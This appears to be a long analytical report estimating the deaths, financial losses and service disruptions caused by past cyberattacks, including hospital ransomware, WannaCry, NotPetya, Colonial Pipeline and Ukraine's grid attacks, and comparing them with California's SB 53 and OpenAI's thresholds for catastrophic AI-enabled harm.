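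Comparing death rates before and during an attack would be misleading, because a hospital under attack treats a different mix of patients. In the manuscript's data, ambulance arrivals fell by 26% in the first week. The economists therefore focused on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, since neither those patients nor the hospital could have known it was coming.

Those patients tend to be sicker than patients discharged earlier, because a long stay is more likely to overlap with any given date. To account for this, the study used a difference-in-differences comparison, as the NotPetya study did. It measured the gap in death rates between the two groups at attacked hospitals, then subtracted the same gap at hospitals that weren't under attack.

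The economists used two comparison groups. One was hospitals in the same state but a different hospital market, so that patients diverted from the attacked hospital wouldn't affect them. The other was hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later.

In the results published by Neprash and colleagues, an attack added 1.27 percentage points to the in-hospital death rate with the first group and 1.40 points with the second. The average rate was about 3.7%, so these are rises of 34% and 38%. The first estimate has a standard error of 0.44 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points. Without the two largest attacks, the estimates fall to 1.15 and 1.26 points, and the first is no longer significant at the 5% level.

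Other results make it more believable that the attacks caused the deaths. In the manuscript, the rise was larger, at 1.28 to 1.87 points, in the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care. There was no significant rise among patients in neighbouring hospitals.

The total most often quoted is 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, as SecureWorld (2024) reported. Paubox, a company that sells secure email to healthcare providers, notes that this range comes from an earlier working version and isn't in the published paper. The range fits the manuscript's estimates if about 5,500 Medicare patients were in hospital when an attack began. Applying the published estimates to the same 5,500 patients gives a slightly higher total:

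| Version | Comparison hospitals | Added to the death rate | Deaths among 5,500 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscript | Same state, different market | 0.77 points | About 42 |
| Manuscript | Attacked later | 1.2 points | About 66 |
| Published | Same state, different market | 1.27 points | About 70 |
| Published | Attacked later | 1.40 points | About 77 |

The 5,500 figure is inferred from the published range, but the uncertainty in the death rate matters more. The 95% interval for the first published estimate corresponds to about 20 to 120 deaths.

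The true number could be higher than any of these. The study covers only traditional Medicare, so it leaves out younger patients and people with private Medicare plans. It also misses anyone who died before a hospital admitted them. The manuscript reports a smaller rise, of about half a point, among patients admitted during the first week of an attack, and the quoted total seems to exclude them. However, that rise is harder to interpret because hospitals change which patients they accept.

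But the manuscript found no rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of these deaths may not be extra. Some of the patients may have been close to death already, and the attack shortened their lives by days or weeks. Disrupted hospitals may also have been slower to move dying patients to a hospice, which would change where they died but not when. Or the 30-day measure may be too noisy to show the effect.

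No independent team appears to have repeated the study with other data. The University of Minnesota has announced a follow-up on rural hospitals and hospitals that serve many poor patients (McDill, 2026, *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*), but Neprash is leading it too.

Other evidence is much weaker. In a 2022 survey that TechTarget describes, 45% of 517 healthcare leaders said that cyberattacks had harmed patients, and 53% of those, or about a quarter of everyone surveyed, said that death rates had risen. These answers were impressions, and nobody checked them against death records.

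### Three individual cases

The first death widely blamed on ransomware was in Germany. In September 2020, an attack disabled about 30 servers at Düsseldorf University Hospital, which stopped admitting new patients. An ambulance took a woman with an aortic aneurysm to Wuppertal, 32 kilometres away, and she died shortly after arriving. DW's *Police probe lethal cyberattack on hospital* reported that the state justice ministry initially suggested the delay had killed her, and prosecutors opened an inquiry into negligent homicide.

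CCDCOE's *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, an entry in an online legal toolkit, reports that a two-month inquiry into a woman's death linked to the attack concluded that she would probably have died anyway. Vumetric's *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death* (2020) describes how prosecutors reached that view using an autopsy, medical advice and a minute-by-minute reconstruction. They examined only one death. The hospital also cancelled hundreds of operations and other procedures, and harm from those delays would be much harder to find.

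A mother in Alabama sued Springhill hospital and her doctor over the death of her baby, who was born there during a cyberattack. She argued that staff at the nurses' station would normally have watched the heart rate monitor as a second check, and that the attack prevented this. *A Hospital Hit by Hackers, a Baby in Distress* (Wall Street Journal, 2021) reported that the hospital denied wrongdoing and said it had been safe to stay open. The doctor knew about the attack but believed that the mother could safely give birth there. Even on the mother's account, the attack would have contributed to the death alongside the hospital's decision to stay open and the doctor's decision to deliver the baby there.

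The strongest case is in London, where the Qilin ransomware group attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors, on 3 June 2024. Hospitals cancelled more than 10,000 appointments. A year later, King's College Hospital's trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption and that "a long wait for a blood test result" was one of several contributing factors (BBC, *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*, 2025). According to Claims Journal (2025), this was the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had contributed to a death.

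The trust did not claim that the patient would have lived if the result had come on time, so the Synnovis finding is weaker than the claim prosecutors tested in Düsseldorf. California's law requires that an AI model "materially contribute" to the harm, but it doesn't specify how large a part the attack itself must play before a death counts. Whether the London patient's death counts might depend on whether a court accepts any material contribution or requires proof that the patient would otherwise have survived.

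The attack would fall far short of California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The BBC cites a Health Service Journal count of 170 incidents in which patient care suffered, one with severe harm and 14 with moderate harm. Even if all 15 of those cases counted as serious injuries, the total including the death would be 16.

### Statistical deaths and single incidents

The American study found deaths that no coroner or prosecutor had identified, but only by combining many attacks. Its figures imply that the average attacked hospital had about 34 Medicare patients on the day of the attack and about half an extra death among them. One or two of those patients would probably have died anyway, and that number varies by about one by chance. A researcher looking at one hospital would therefore see nothing unusual, and nobody could tell which patient the attack had killed.

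Legal harm thresholds mostly apply to a single event. Together, the American attacks caused an estimated 70 to 77 deaths, which would meet California's threshold of more than 50. But the 74 attacks caused an average of about one death each among Medicare patients, and probably none came near the threshold alone. More attacks would raise the total without bringing any single attack closer to it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cookeville Medical Center Notifies Patients After July 2025 Ransomware Attack* (2026) cites a count of 134 confirmed attacks on US healthcare providers in 2025. If a fifth of these hit hospitals, as in the earlier database, and each of those caused one death, there would have been about 27 deaths that year from 27 separate incidents.

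OpenAI's definition requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, but they do not have to come from a single incident. The US death toll over six years would be well below that threshold, even if deaths among all patients were ten times the Medicare figure.

Deaths also take a long time to count. The Düsseldorf inquiry took two months, the London trust took a year, and the American study appeared more than four years after the last attack it covers. A law that requires a report within 15 days can't rely on a final death toll. Deaths work better as a measure before an event, when a developer is judging whether its model creates too much risk. The developer can estimate deaths by multiplying the number of patients an attack would affect by the extra risk of death to each.

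By the same arithmetic, a single attack at the American rate would have to hit roughly 110 hospitals at once to cause 51 extra deaths among Medicare patients, or fewer hospitals if we include other patients. The largest attack in the American data hit 22 hospitals, while WannaCry infected or disrupted 80 trusts. Based on these past attacks, we have no reason to think that a mass-casualty attack is impossible.

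The death rate would probably rise if an attack also disabled nearby hospitals, because emergency patients would have nowhere close to go. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients whom an attacked hospital couldn't treat, and English hospitals did much the same during WannaCry. Ghafur and colleagues estimate that infecting every English trust would have cut A&E visits by about 21,000 in a week, and they write that nobody understands what would happen to those patients.

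## How much worse the past attacks could have been

Ghafur's team asked what would have happened if WannaCry had infected every hospital trust in England. Insurers also consider worse versions of real attacks, because recorded losses depend partly on luck, such as the kill switch that halted most of WannaCry's spread after about seven hours. Estimates of what the 2017 worms could have cost without such luck range from tens of billions of dollars to trillions. Halstead and Righetti settle on about $100 billion, ten times the usual figure for NotPetya.

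### Changing one detail of a real event

In *Reimagining history* (Lloyd's, 2017), the catastrophe modeller Gordon Woo and two co-authors from the insurance industry call a worse version of a past event a "downward counterfactual." Psychologists find that people think far more often of better versions, or upward counterfactuals, such as "if only the alarm had worked."

One example is an Air Canada flight that nearly landed on a taxiway in San Francisco in July 2017, where four full aircraft were waiting to take off. The pilot pulled up about 30 metres above the ground. Nobody was hurt, so a database of losses would not include it. But if he had pulled up five seconds later, he would have hit one of the aircraft, which could have been the worst aviation disaster in history.

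Floods in Thailand show that a worse version of a past event can later happen. In 1995, two dams held back much of the water from very heavy rain. Similar rain fell in 2011, but the dams were already full because managers had been worried about a shortage, and the floods did about $46 billion of direct damage. A 1995 analysis of the same rain with full dams would have described the 2011 floods fairly well.

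The method suits cyberattacks because there have been few large ones, and how far each one went depended on small details. It is also easy to explain, because a company's board can follow a story that changes one fact about a real disaster, even if it might doubt an invented one. But the method doesn't limit how many facts an analyst can change. Enough changes can turn any attack into a catastrophe, so each change needs its own justification.

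Lloyd's considers two ways WannaCry could have gone differently. Attackers could have released the worm before Microsoft issued its fix on 14 March 2017, or the kill switch could have gone undiscovered. Lloyd's expects a much greater loss in the first case but gives no figure. *Reimagining History* (2017), a blog post by RMS, the risk-modelling company that worked on the Lloyd's report, suggests that an attack before the fix might have cost ten times as much. Based on the earlier estimates of $1 billion to $4 billion, that would be $10 billion to $40 billion.

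Removing WannaCry's kill switch is a smaller change to what happened than moving the attack to before Microsoft's fix. Its makers only had to avoid a mistake to release it without the kill switch. EternalBlue leaked only after Microsoft had issued the fix, so for an earlier attack North Korea would have needed to get the exploit some other way or find a similar flaw itself.

### WannaCry without the kill switch

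Before encrypting a computer's files, WannaCry tried to contact a gibberish web address. If it got a reply, it stopped. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, noticed that nobody owned the address and registered it for a small fee, which made most new infections harmless. Some still did damage because certain firewalls blocked the address. It is unclear why the makers included the check. Hutchins has said that parts of the code suggest the worm got out earlier than they intended.

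WannaCry had infected about 230,000 computers by the time a researcher activated its kill switch. The security company Kryptos Logic claimed that the kill switch prevented 14 million to 16 million infections and reinfections. That is at least 60 times the number of computers actually infected, but it may count the same computer several times.

Halstead and Righetti estimate how the worm would have grown if infections had kept doubling every 1.2 hours:

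infections after t more hours = 230,000 × 2^(t ÷ 1.2)

Six more hours is five doublings, which multiplies the total by 32, and twelve more hours is ten doublings, which multiplies it by 1,024. The calculation also assumes that no computer had Microsoft's fix, so it makes both of the changes that Lloyd's describes. Under that assumption, about 400 million computers, those running Windows 8 or earlier, would have been vulnerable.

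The table shows the formula's results, first without and then with a correction for the worm running out of targets. As the worm spreads, more of its attempts reach computers it has already infected, so its growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the 400 million not yet infected.

| Further hours | Infections, constant doubling | Infections, with targets running out | Halstead and Righetti's damage estimate |
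|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230,000 | 230,000 | $2 billion |
| 2 | 730,000 | 730,000 | $6 billion |
| 6 | 7.4 million | 7.2 million | $66 billion |
| 8 | 23 million | 22 million | $210 billion |
| 10 | 74 million | 63 million | $674 billion |
| 12 | 236 million | 148 million | $2.2 trillion |

Halstead and Righetti's own infection counts are slightly higher (737,000 after two hours, 8 million after six and 248 million after twelve), probably because the doubling time they published is rounded. The damage column assumes that every infection costs the same amount, about $8,700. At twelve hours the damage comes to nearly 3% of the world's yearly output, and an hour later the formula gives more infections than there were vulnerable computers. Halstead and Righetti call the model simple and unreliable, and consider its results too high.

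### Why the doubling would have slowed

The 1.2-hour doubling time may be wrong. At that rate, the worm would have doubled fewer than six times in seven hours, growing 57-fold, so it would have needed about 4,000 infected computers at the start to reach 230,000. If it began with a handful, it must have doubled every half hour or so on average. In that case, it had probably slowed a good deal by the time Hutchins registered the address, and might have kept slowing.

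Halstead and Righetti cite *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that the WannaCry outbreak grew exponentially. But that study's data came from 15 runs of WannaCry on an isolated network of 51 virtual machines, not from the outbreak itself. The worm infected only 14% to 29% of the machines it contacted, perhaps because some were immune. In most runs, the number of infected machines quickly reached its maximum and stopped growing. A network that small can't show how a worm spreads across the internet, and Chernikova and colleagues limit their claims to spread within one organisation.

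Their model is more useful for showing why the fix mattered. R0, a term from epidemiology, is here the number of computers that one infected computer infects when none are immune. If a share p of computers is immune, the number falls to R0 × (1 − p), and the outbreak dies out once that is below one. With an R0 of 3, protecting more than two-thirds of computers is enough, but they lack that protection until a fix exists.

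The doubling time is from the actual outbreak, when many computers already had the fix. WannaCry searched for vulnerable computers partly by trying random internet addresses, so it would have found them sooner if there had been more of them. Early growth in the scenario without a fix should therefore be faster than the table shows.

Correcting for the worm running out of targets lowers the figure by only about 5% after eight hours, so a slowdown in the first hours would have to come mainly from defenders. They can disconnect their computers and install the fix if there is one, and more of them do so the longer an attack lasts. Halstead and Righetti think the spread would have slowed substantially after the worm had infected a third to a half of vulnerable computers, and that defenders' reactions make damage above $200 billion less plausible. Attackers could get round this by having the worm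 wait before doing visible damage, although such a worm would be harder to write.

Disconnecting systems also causes losses. Colonial Pipeline stopped its own fuel deliveries, and some English hospital trusts that WannaCry never infected lost services because they took precautions. Defenders who react quickly reduce infections by more than they reduce losses.

A separate problem with the damage estimate is that costs don't rise in proportion to infections. If a worm infects 100 of a company's 1,000 computers, the company may have to stop work. Infecting the other 900 adds repair bills but few lost sales. Repairs also get cheaper per computer, since technicians can reuse a method that works. Halstead and Righetti guess that this makes damage above $100 billion less plausible.

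### Scaling up from Ukraine

Two other estimates assume that NotPetya had hit every country as hard as it hit Ukraine. NotPetya mostly spread inside company networks. Halstead and Righetti think it could easily have been changed to spread between networks too, as WannaCry did.

One estimate applies the unreliable figure from Ukraine's finance minister, a loss of 0.5% of national output, to the whole world. With world output at $81.7 trillion, the loss would be $408 billion. Halstead and Righetti have little confidence in the result. Ukraine was also unusually exposed because a large share of its companies used the same tax software. No tax program was that widely used worldwide, so a similar global attack would need another way into millions of companies.

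The other estimate starts from a Ukrainian official's claim that NotPetya destroyed 5% of the country's computers. The same share of the world's 2 billion computers would be 100 million, and Halstead and Righetti assume that each would cost $500 to replace. They give the total as $25 billion, but 100 million × $500 is $50 billion; $25 billion would be correct at $250 per computer.

Even $50 billion leaves out lost sales and losses to customers. If repairs made up 40% of direct losses, as they did at Mondelez and Nuance, the direct losses would total about $125 billion. But $500 per computer may be too high, because NotPetya wiped disks without breaking the machines.

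### The insurers' worm

Insurers have a more detailed estimate in CyRiM's *Bashe attack* (2019), which describes an imaginary ransomware worm that arrives by email, encrypts every computer it can reach on a company's network and forwards itself to everyone in the victim's address book. CyRiM was a cyber risk project led by a university in Singapore, with Lloyd's among its founding members, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies did the modelling. The researchers scored each industry by its past infections and its defences, estimated how many companies the worm would infect, and added up clean-up costs, ransoms and lost revenue.

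| | Least severe | Middle | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of devices running a targeted system | 43% | 97% | 97% |
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Computers encrypted | About 30 million | About 60 million | About 73 million |
| Direct losses | $59 billion | $110 billion | $133 billion |
| Indirect losses | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
| Total | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |

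Halstead and Righetti inferred the second and third figures for encrypted computers. In the most severe version, the worm also deletes backups. The United States bears about half of the total loss in each version. Ransoms account for only $1 billion to $2 billion, so nearly all the harm comes from stopped work, as it did with WannaCry.

Lloyd's publicised the most severe version in its announcement, *Global ransomware attack could cost businesses almost $200bn, new study finds*, where it gave the loss as $193 billion and said that the worm encrypts 30 million devices within a day. But the 30 million figure belongs to the version that costs $85 billion, so dividing $193 billion by 30 million gives more than twice the intended cost per device.

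CyRiM calls the scenario a stress test and "not a prediction." It estimates that insurers would pay only 9% to 14% of the loss and concludes that companies have too little cover. Insurers have an interest in that conclusion, but also in not understating the loss, because they would have to pay $10 billion to $27 billion in claims, more than a year's income from cyber policies at the time.

Some of the scenario's differences from WannaCry lower its estimate, and others raise it. Bashe needs an employee to open an email, while WannaCry needed no action from anyone, so a real worm might reach more companies. The modellers also assumed that a worm usually infects 10% to 20% of a company's computers. NotPetya infected about 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank, and WannaCry reportedly infected the same share at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica. But even in the mildest version of Bashe,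 the worm works on 43% of the world's devices, about twice WannaCry's share.

Bashe also conflicts with the main study of NotPetya. Bashe's indirect losses are less than half of its direct losses, whereas Crosignani and colleagues found that NotPetya's indirect losses were four times its direct losses. Applying their ratio to Bashe's mildest version would raise the total from $85 billion to $295 billion. The two studies define direct losses differently, but that explains only part of the gap, and nobody has published enough of Bashe's calculation to settle which ratio is better.

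In 2019, two years after NotPetya caused $10 billion in losses, CyRiM wrote that there had "yet to be a coordinated attack that causes catastrophic-level losses." These insurers evidently didn't regard a loss of that size as a catastrophe.

### The CrowdStrike outage

An accident on 19 July 2024 partly tested these numbers. The security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines but about 37 times as many as WannaCry infected. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed procedures.

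Parametrix, a cloud outage insurer, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. This leaves out other victims' losses, so dividing it by all 8.5 million computers understates the cost per machine, but the result is still a useful comparison.

| Event | Computers | Estimated loss | Loss per computer | Computers needed for a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
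| CrowdStrike outage | 8.5 million | $5.4 billion | About $640 | About 157 million |
| Bashe, least severe | 30 million | $85 billion | About $2,800 | About 35 million |
| WannaCry | 230,000 | $2 billion | About $8,700 | About 12 million |
| NotPetya | 664,000 | $10 billion | About $15,000 | About 7 million |

The two larger events cost much less per computer than the two smaller ones, which fits the argument that damage grows more slowly than infections. But the events also caused different kinds of damage. The CrowdStrike fault destroyed no data, and the company reported that almost all affected machines were working again within a week, whereas NotPetya's victims had to rebuild their systems from nothing.

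The CrowdStrike outage also has a worst-case version. If the update had wiped the same 8.5 million computers, the loss would have been about $24 billion at Bashe's rate and $128 billion at NotPetya's. An attacker would not need a worm, because CrowdStrike's own update system reached every machine. NotPetya entered Ukrainian companies in a similar way, through the maker of their tax software. The attacker would have to take over a security company's release process, which is presumably much better protected than the small tax software maker's, and CrowdStrike has since said that it will release such updates in stages. But the accident showed that a faulty update can disable millions of computers at large organisations within hours.

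### What a worm could cost today

Halstead and Righetti's figure of about $100 billion applies to 2017. For a worm today, they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion. The lower end matches NotPetya, and the upper end is close to the middle version of Bashe. They don't set the upper end higher because they think security has improved and that the worst versions of the 2017 worms would therefore be near the limit of what is feasible now.

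Much of the improvement is in Windows. WannaCry worked only on Windows 8 and earlier, and most victims ran Windows 7. Microsoft said Windows 10 had no known WannaCry infections and also stopped or limited NotPetya. Microsoft was selling Windows 10 at the time, so its account isn't independent evidence, but the pattern of WannaCry infections supports it. Security software now also looks for unusual behaviour, such as one computer suddenly contacting thousands of others, so it can catch a worm nobody has seen before.

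Users now install fixes faster too. One study of data from 2008 to 2014 suggests that half of users took around 100 days to install a fix, while Microsoft has reported that 80% to 90% of Windows fixes are in place after a month. Faster installation would have prevented many WannaCry infections, but it doesn't protect against a flaw that Microsoft doesn't yet know about. Old systems also remain a weakness. Microsoft ended standard support for Windows 10 in October 2025, so computers that still run it no longer get fixes by default.

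Halstead and Righetti admit that, without classified information about what governments can do, it is hard to judge how these defences would cope with a new worm. Their range is also inconsistent with their risk model, which uses $1 billion to $150 billion. The geometric midpoint is about $39 billion for the first range and $12 billion for the second, so a reader could take two figures for a typical major worm from the same report that differ by a factor of about three.

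Both ranges end below OpenAI's level for severe harm, about $200 billion. Only the estimates that Halstead and Righetti distrust, such as the $408 billion based on Ukraine's output, would reach it in a single attack. Their range for today is far above California's $1 billion threshold, and the clean-up alone costs $8 billion in the mildest version of the Bashe scenario. Whether a worm on this scale counts as catastrophic therefore depends on which threshold a developer uses.

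### Worse versions of the power cuts

The Ukrainian blackouts were short partly because the attackers did little lasting damage to equipment. Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers in Kyiv in 2016 intended to cause physical damage but failed because of mistakes in their software. If he is right, the natural worst-case version changes only the length of the outage. If the roughly 230,000 customers had been without power for two weeks instead of an hour, the total would have been 77 million customer-hours. At the $20 to $50 per customer-hour implied by the 2003 North American blackout, the outage would have cost $1.5 billion to $3.9 billion.

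That estimate is probably too high, because incomes in Ukraine are lower and operators could have brought in electricity over other lines long before they replaced the damaged equipment. But if the attackers had not made one mistake, the minor blackout might have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

*Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, describes a much more damaging attack. In its scenario, attackers damage 50 generators in the northeastern United States, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC lose power. The report estimates that this would cost the US economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

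The 2003 blackout provides a rough check on the scenario. At 2.5 people per connection, 93 million people are about 37 million customers. At $20 to $50 per customer-hour, a $243 billion loss means the average customer is without power for five to fourteen days. In 2003, almost everyone had power back within four days. The scenario's cost therefore depends on damage that takes a long time to repair.

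There is limited evidence that attackers could destroy 50 generators at once. In a 2007 test, engineers at a US government laboratory wrecked a diesel generator with digital commands, so this kind of damage is possible, but no attacker is known to have done it on a working power grid. The scenario changes the target, the number of machines and the type of damage, so it is much further from any real event than a version of WannaCry without its kill switch.

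### What two worms say about the odds

To estimate how often major worms occur, Halstead and Righetti count those that damaged data and cost at least $1 billion. There have been two since 2009, a rate of about 13% a year (2 ÷ 16). Together the two cost roughly $11 billion, or about $0.7 billion a year, which Halstead and Righetti round to the order of $1 billion.

Two events are very little evidence. If such worms arrive at random at a constant average rate, two in 16 years would be unsurprising for any yearly probability from about 1.5% to 36%. The count is also debatable. WannaCry is included only if it cost at least $1 billion, the bottom of the estimated range. Both worms used the same leaked exploit and appeared within seven weeks of each other, so the leak arguably counts as one event, which would halve the rate to about 6%. Starting the count in 2009 leaves out the years around 2000,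 when individual hackers regularly released large worms.

No comparable worm appeared from 2018 to 2025. That is consistent with improved defences, but even if the chance of such a worm had stayed at 13% a year, there would have been about a one-in-three chance of seeing none in those eight years. Awiszus and colleagues built a simulated network to study such outbreaks partly because data on past incidents are scarce and the systems under attack keep changing.

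Larger collections of cyber losses give some idea of how rare the biggest ones are. In *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), 85% of events cost less than $2 million, 5% cost more than $10 million, 1.4% more than $100 million and 0.17% more than $1 billion. A few huge losses raised the average above the loss in 90% of the events. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) uses losses from 2008 to 2020 and finds distributions so uneven that the average has no finite value, so the average of the recorded losses keeps jumping as new extreme losses occur, however much data researchers collect.

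Losses above $1 billion were about eight times rarer than losses above $100 million. If that ratio held for each further tenfold increase, about one in 68 events above $1 billion would exceed $100 billion. Given a 13% annual chance of a worm causing losses above $1 billion, a $100 billion worm would then occur roughly once in 540 years. But losses above $100 million were only 3.6 times rarer than losses above $10 million, and with that ratio, a $100 billion worm would occur about once a century.

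The expected annual cost of worms depends on how often a $100 billion worm occurs. Once in 540 years would add about $0.2 billion a year to the $0.7 billion from the two real worms. Once a century would add about $1 billion a year, more than doubling the total. Neither estimate is a good guide to worms, because most of the recorded losses are from incidents at single organisations. A worm causes losses at thousands of organisations at once, and only two cases since 2009 show how large those losses can get.

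## Money, lost services or deaths: which should define catastrophe

If every estimated loss counts, NotPetya cost about ten times California's harm level of $1 billion, and WannaCry cost between one and four times that level. The other three attacks cost far less than $1 billion. None of the five comes near OpenAI's level of "hundreds of billions of dollars", counted in the table as $200 billion, its lowest reading. The table compares only dollar amounts and leaves out California's condition on human oversight.

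| Attack | Estimated cost | Service lost | Compared with California's $1 billion | Compared with OpenAI's $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | About $10 billion | Shipping, medicines and other goods, for days or weeks | 10 times | 5% |
| WannaCry | $1 billion to $4 billion | In England, about 13,500 outpatient appointments | 1 to 4 times | 0.5% to 2% |
| Colonial Pipeline | About $140 million | Up to 550 million gallons of fuel over five and a half days | 14% | 0.07% |
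| Stuxnet | $10 million to $100 million in centrifuges | None to the public | 1% to 10% | 0.05% or less |
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | At most $70 million | 225,000 to 1.35 million customer-hours of power | 7% or less | 0.04% or less |

No public inquiry has shown that any of these attacks killed anyone, so they can't be ranked by deaths. Ranking them by financial loss puts NotPetya first and the Ukrainian power cut near the bottom. Ranking them by lost services puts Stuxnet last, although it may have mattered more to relations between states than any of the others.

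### Whether lost revenue is a loss of property

NotPetya exceeds California's figure by a wide margin only if lost sales and profits count, but SB 53 counts only "damage to, or loss of, property." If that phrase covers only the cost of restoring systems, the total for the eight companies in the main study is roughly $0.7 billion, which falls short. If it covers everything the companies reported, the total is $1.8 billion, or $9.1 billion with their customers' lost profits.

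Lawyers could make two arguments for the broad reading. First, the law covers intangible property and excludes falls in share value, an exclusion lawmakers would hardly have needed if only wrecked machines and wiped files counted. Second, a company that can't use its computers for three weeks has lost them for that time, and courts sometimes value such a loss by the profit the property would have earned.

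The narrow reading, which excludes lost sales, has better support. People own shares, so a fall in their value could pass for damage to property, and lawmakers had to exclude it explicitly. They had less reason to exclude a company's future sales, which it doesn't yet own. They also dropped the word "money" from an earlier draft. In a 2024 case about insurance for "direct physical loss or damage to property," California's Supreme Court held that a business closed by the pandemic generally couldn't claim, because the virus had not altered its buildings. SB 53 doesn't include the words "direct physical," so wiped data would probably count. But the court also distinguished between losing property and losing the income it brings in.

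International lawyers have disagreed on the related question of whether an operation that stops a system working, without physically damaging it, counts as an "attack." In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) report this split among the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, a study of how the law of war applies to hacking.

On the narrow reading, even the most expensive cyberattack on Britain would fall short of California's threshold. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), nearly all of it in lost output. The carmaker's own costs had reached nearly £260 million (about $340 million) by the end of 2025, a third of California's threshold, according to Evo's *Jaguar Land Rover losses continue post cyber attack* (2026).

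Until a court rules, a developer has to choose a reading for its own framework. The broad reading is safer, because a framework that covers $1 billion in total losses also covers $1 billion in property damage.

### What money counts and what it leaves out

Halstead and Righetti counted only economic losses because these are easier to analyse than other harms and depend less on classified information. Counting economic losses still requires deciding what to include. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, the British non-profit that produced the Jaguar Land Rover estimate, includes business interruption, the cost of responding to the incident and extortion payments, according to IT Brew (2025). It leaves out regulatory fines and apology payments. Leaving out fines makes sense because a fine moves money from a company to the government and destroys nothing. A ransom also only moves money, but it usually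 leaves the country and pays for more crime.

The moral objection to a threshold written only in dollars is that it would treat the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and the NotPetya cyberattack as equal. The usual estimate of the damage is around $10 billion for each, but the tsunami also killed about 230,000 people. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) takes its definition of catastrophe from the American judge Richard Posner, who wrote of "enormous losses often having a large non-monetary component." Posner placed the tsunami at the lower end of his scale.

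Much of the reason is that the tsunami mostly hit poor places, where buildings and incomes are worth fewer dollars. Ukraine's loss from NotPetya looks small in dollars for the same reason. Its finance minister put the loss at 0.5% of national output, or about $560 million, little more than half of California's figure. An attack that took 0.5% of American output in the same year would have cost nearly $100 billion. Jaguar Land Rover's £1.9 billion was about 0.06% of British output. The minister's figure is shaky, but even if he overstated the loss fourfold, NotPetya would still have taken twice as large a share of Ukraine's output as the carmaker's stoppage took of Britain's.

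The standard correction in welfare economics gives each dollar more weight the poorer the person who loses it. In the simplest version, halving a person's income doubles the weight. Incomes in Ukraine were a tenth to a twentieth of those in the other affected countries, so its $560 million loss would count as $5.6 billion to $11 billion. Ukraine's loss alone would then be about as large as the usual figure for the whole attack.

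A lawmaker could instead set the harm level as a share of national output, but the level would then be very low in small economies. In a country with an output of $2 billion a year, 0.5% is $10 million, and an ordinary ransomware attack on a port or a bank could cause that much damage. A developer that sells one model worldwide would have to treat that attack as a catastrophe. Weighted dollars avoid this problem, but the weighted figure doesn't appear in any company's accounts.

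Stuxnet is the other hard case for defining catastrophe by money. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses it, rather than the costly worms of 2017, as the historical precedent for catastrophic hacking. The paper's definition of catastrophe includes severe disruption of the global social and political order, which a secret attack on a nuclear programme could plausibly cause. Someone ranking attacks by dollar losses would not have chosen Stuxnet. Those who prefer money can answer that nobody has measured what the attack did to Iran's programme. Estimates of the delay run from almost nothing to two years, so a harm level set to include Stuxnet could not be based on a reliable number.

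### Lost services

The British government's definition of the worst cyber incidents starts with disrupted services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on hacking, and the police sort incidents into six categories, with Category 1 the worst. According to NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents*, a Category 1 attack causes "sustained disruption of UK essential services" or affects national security, and leads to severe economic or social consequences or to deaths.

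The two attacks on fuel and power become relevant again if catastrophe is defined by lost services. Colonial's financial losses were modest, but the pipeline supplies more than 50 million people. A similar stoppage of a British pipeline would fit Category 2, which covers a serious impact on essential services or a large proportion of the population.

The Ukrainian power cuts lasted hours, so a threshold that requires a "sustained" loss of services excludes them. An evening without electricity is hard to call a catastrophe, whatever caused it, even though these are the most famous attacks on any power grid. They are worrying mostly because the same access could have done more damage with more time or fewer mistakes, and a measure of lost services can't count damage that didn't happen.

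A harder problem is that services have no common unit. Fuel is measured in gallons, electricity in customer-hours and hospital care in appointments. One option is to count person-days, the number of people affected multiplied by the days they went without the service. The 2015 attack in Ukraine caused at most about 140,000 person-days without power, assuming 2.5 people per customer. The 2024 attack on heating in Lviv caused about 150,000 person-days without heat. The 2003 North American blackout caused about 25 million person-days without power, assuming an average outage of 12 hours. A harm level of one million person-days would be well above both attacks and well below the blackout.

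The harm from the Colonial Pipeline shutdown is hard to measure in person-days. If one in 20 of the people the pipeline supplies couldn't buy fuel for five days, the total is 12.5 million person-days. If only one in 500 couldn't, it is 500,000. Nobody counted how many people went without fuel, and a driver with half a tank might not have noticed the shortage. In person-days, a week without petrol also counts the same as a week without heating in January.

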